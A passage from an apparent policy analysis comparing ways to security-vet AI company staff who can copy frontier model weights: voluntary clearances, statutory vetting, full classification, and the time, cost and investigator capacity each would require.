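RAND's study suggests that the government could clear AI staff whose work it considers in the national interest, even without a federal contract. DCSA would investigate them fully and then enrol them in continuous vetting. The president would first have to amend the 1995 order, which probably wouldn't require Congress. A clearance, which now permits access to secrets, would become a general certificate of trust.

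It would take less change for an agency to sponsor some of the staff who guard the weights for classified briefings under the existing order. These staff need intelligence about who is trying to steal the weights, which is the purpose Nevo gives for faster clearances. The briefings would cover security engineers and the managers who act on warnings. It would be hard to argue that every researcher with access to weights needs them too, and the rule against stockpiling clearances exists to prevent that kind of claim.

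Non-citizens could not take part under either route. Tamarack, the invented AI company, might have 40 people able to copy its weights, including a Canadian and two Indian engineers. It would have to move those three to other work, or supervise them while everyone else got clearances. Moving three people out of a group of 40 would be manageable unless only they understood the storage system.

An agency would also have to volunteer to pay, because there might be no contract and so no obvious customer. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 invites agencies to help companies with vetting but provides no money for it. Companies could choose whether to join, and the least careful one might stay out.

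Tamarack's 40 people could keep working under the two-person rule while they waited. They already have access, so the company would be no less safe during the investigation than before. New recruits would need a cleared colleague beside them for most of a year.

### Vetting by statute

Congress could require vetting for everyone who can copy the weights of a sufficiently powerful model, without making the weights secret. This is close to how the government treats people who work with anthrax. Mitch and colleagues note that DCSA would need new legal authority, programmes and procedures to investigate people without granting them a clearance.

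In one narrow version of the check, a company would submit names to a lead agency, which would search security databases for ties to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime and return a pass or a fail for each. Chemical plants once had to screen staff and visitors similarly against the government's terrorist watchlist, and the screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such a search is fast and open to people of any nationality, but it can find only those already in a database. A fuller investigation would find more but take longer.

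A statute would also solve some problems that voluntary vetting creates. A company that removed someone after a failed check would be obeying the law, which would give it a defence against a discrimination claim, and Congress could give that person a right of appeal.

Because the work would not be classified, the law could also shorten the wait by letting people start after a preliminary check, with a colleague approving anything they did with the weights. About 80 per cent of government workers whose agencies report the data already start jobs after a preliminary check, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

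Enforcement could follow the mandatory regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's AI centre into a regulator with a five-member board. Any developer that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model would face the strictest tier, with regular audits, quarterly reports and government teams trying to break in. Fines for moderate violations might start at $100,000. Fines for critical violations might start at $10 million, plus $5 million for each day the problem continued, up to perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. The regulator could also stop a company from training models until it fixed the problem. Staff who reported violations would have legal protection, which would address some worries about silencing dissent.

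The threshold would go out of date quickly. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, then after two years a company could match a model trained at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power and avoid the strictest tier. Congress would need to let the regulator lower the threshold or define the tier by what a model can do.

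The sketch relies on fines, but control over access to chips might give the government more leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies should be able to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept government oversight. Staff vetting could be one condition. That would put pressure on companies before they trained a dangerous model, whereas a fine comes afterwards.

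An industry consortium could run a weaker version without a new law. Members would agree on standards, pay outside auditors, and publish which companies had passed. Auditors could check, for example, whether a company had limited its top level of access. Under the SL5 draft, nobody outside the company would check this. But Mitch and colleagues found that industry schemes in electricity and payment cards relied on powers that the government had authorised, and AI developers have no such powers over one another.

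### Classifying frontier work

The most ambitious of the four proposals would classify model weights and training methods and require security clearances for everyone who works on them. The government would have to own or control the work, or Congress would have to pass a law for AI similar to the Atomic Energy Act. This proposal appeals to people who worry about what researchers carry in their heads, because it is the only one that would bring algorithmic insights under the criminal law on classified information.

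Nevo's plan contains a smaller version. The government would build and own a data centre secure enough for SL5, and run it with companies in the way the Energy Department runs its national laboratories. It would first build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. These could hold a model securely in an emergency, if it turned out to be dangerous after a company had trained it. Only vetted people needed to operate the full site could enter it. Nevo puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars, of which vetting would be a tiny part.

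A site like this could protect weights without classifying the whole field. Researchers could keep working elsewhere on ideas and smaller models, and uncleared people could query the protected model through a monitored connection. The site would not stop anyone from leaking a training method learned outside it.

Full classification would stop much of the industry on the first day unless the government prepared for it. Staff without clearances would lose access to their own code while investigators checked their backgrounds, and non-citizens would lose it until they naturalised. The government could reduce the disruption by clearing people before it classified anything, but it would have to do so under one of the other designs. It would also need to decide what to do about papers, laptops and models that people in other countries already had.

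Belfield prefers a project shared between the United States and its allies to a national one, partly because more countries would see it as legitimate. Partners would run the largest training projects at facilities with extensive security. Sharing the project might reduce the loss of foreign researchers, since a British researcher could hold a British clearance. Each ally would have to trust the others' vetting, and a spy cleared by any one of them could reach the shared work. Chinese and Indian citizens, who make up much of the talent pool, would still be excluded.

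### Time, money and capacity

The number of people covered matters more than any other choice. The table compares clearing 300 people (about 50 at each of six companies) with clearing 20,000 (a rough figure for everyone at the leading developers).

| | 300 people | 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, at 243 days each (contractor staff, all cases, spring 2026) | 200 person-years | 13,300 person-years |
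| Waiting, at 148 days each (government-wide, fastest 90%, early 2026) | 122 person-years | 8,100 person-years |
| Waiting, at the official target of 75 days each | 62 person-years | 4,100 person-years |
| Share of a year's initial high-tier investigations | 0.2% | 14% |
| Investigations, at an assumed $10,000 each | $3 million | $200 million |
| Continuous vetting, each year | $28,000 | $1.8 million |

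The shares are based on the Performance Accountability Council's count of about 142,000 initial high-tier investigations in the year to March 2026. The waiting times are less certain, because GAO has repeatedly found the government's figures unreliable. But any plausible error in them is far smaller than the difference between clearing 300 people and clearing 20,000.

Less work would be lost than the time spent waiting, because most staff could keep working on commercial projects or under supervision. If supervision reduced the output of 300 people by a fifth for 243 days, the loss would be about 40 person-years. At an assumed $500,000 per engineer-year, that is $20 million, nearly seven times the cost of investigating them. If the work were classified and no one could work on it before a clearance decision, the loss could approach the full 200 person-years of waiting.

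Statutory vetting with a preliminary check would sharply reduce the total wait. Preliminary decisions on high-tier posts have recently taken 24 days on average. At that rate, 300 people would wait about 20 person-years between them.

Published prices suggest that investigations themselves are cheap by the AI industry's standards. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* set the Pentagon's 2026 price at $338 for the lowest of the five old tiers and $735 for Tier 2, including the final decision. DCSA did not change its prices for initial investigations for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Top Secret cases cost more because they involve interviews. The table's $10,000 should be generous, since it is nearly fourteen times the Tier 2 price. Continuous vetting costs $91.80 a person each year, according to DCSA.

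Cost is therefore a poor reason to reject vetting or restrict it to a few people, and investigators' time is a better one. DCSA completes about 2,700 initial high-tier cases a week, so 20,000 more would add roughly seven weeks of work to its year. The true figure would probably be higher, because many AI researchers have studied or worked abroad or have relatives there, and such cases tend to be slow.

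About 14,200 high-tier investigations a year fall in the slowest tenth. If all 20,000 AI staff took this long to investigate, the number of slow cases would more than double, and if half did, it would rise by 70 per cent. Intelligence officers and missile engineers would then wait longer, because the same investigators handle their cases. DCSA's backlog was already growing by June 2026, before anyone had asked it to take on AI companies. Adding only 300 slow cases would increase their number by about 2 per cent.

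The workload would fall after the first 20,000 investigations. If 15 per cent of those people left each year and companies replaced them, DCSA would need to investigate about 3,000 newcomers annually, or 2 per cent of its high-tier work. The government could also spread the first 20,000 investigations over several years, starting with the people closest to the weights.

Depending on the government for vetting is also risky because Congress sometimes fails to fund it. During the autumn 2025 funding lapse, DCSA's *Some industry personnel and security clearances to resume* (2025) announced that the agency would resume processing contractors' clearances on November 3, but only for companies supporting work that the Pentagon had exempted from the shutdown. Such a lapse now delays some classified projects. If all frontier work were classified, a lapse could stop AI companies from bringing in new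 researchers until Congress passed a budget.
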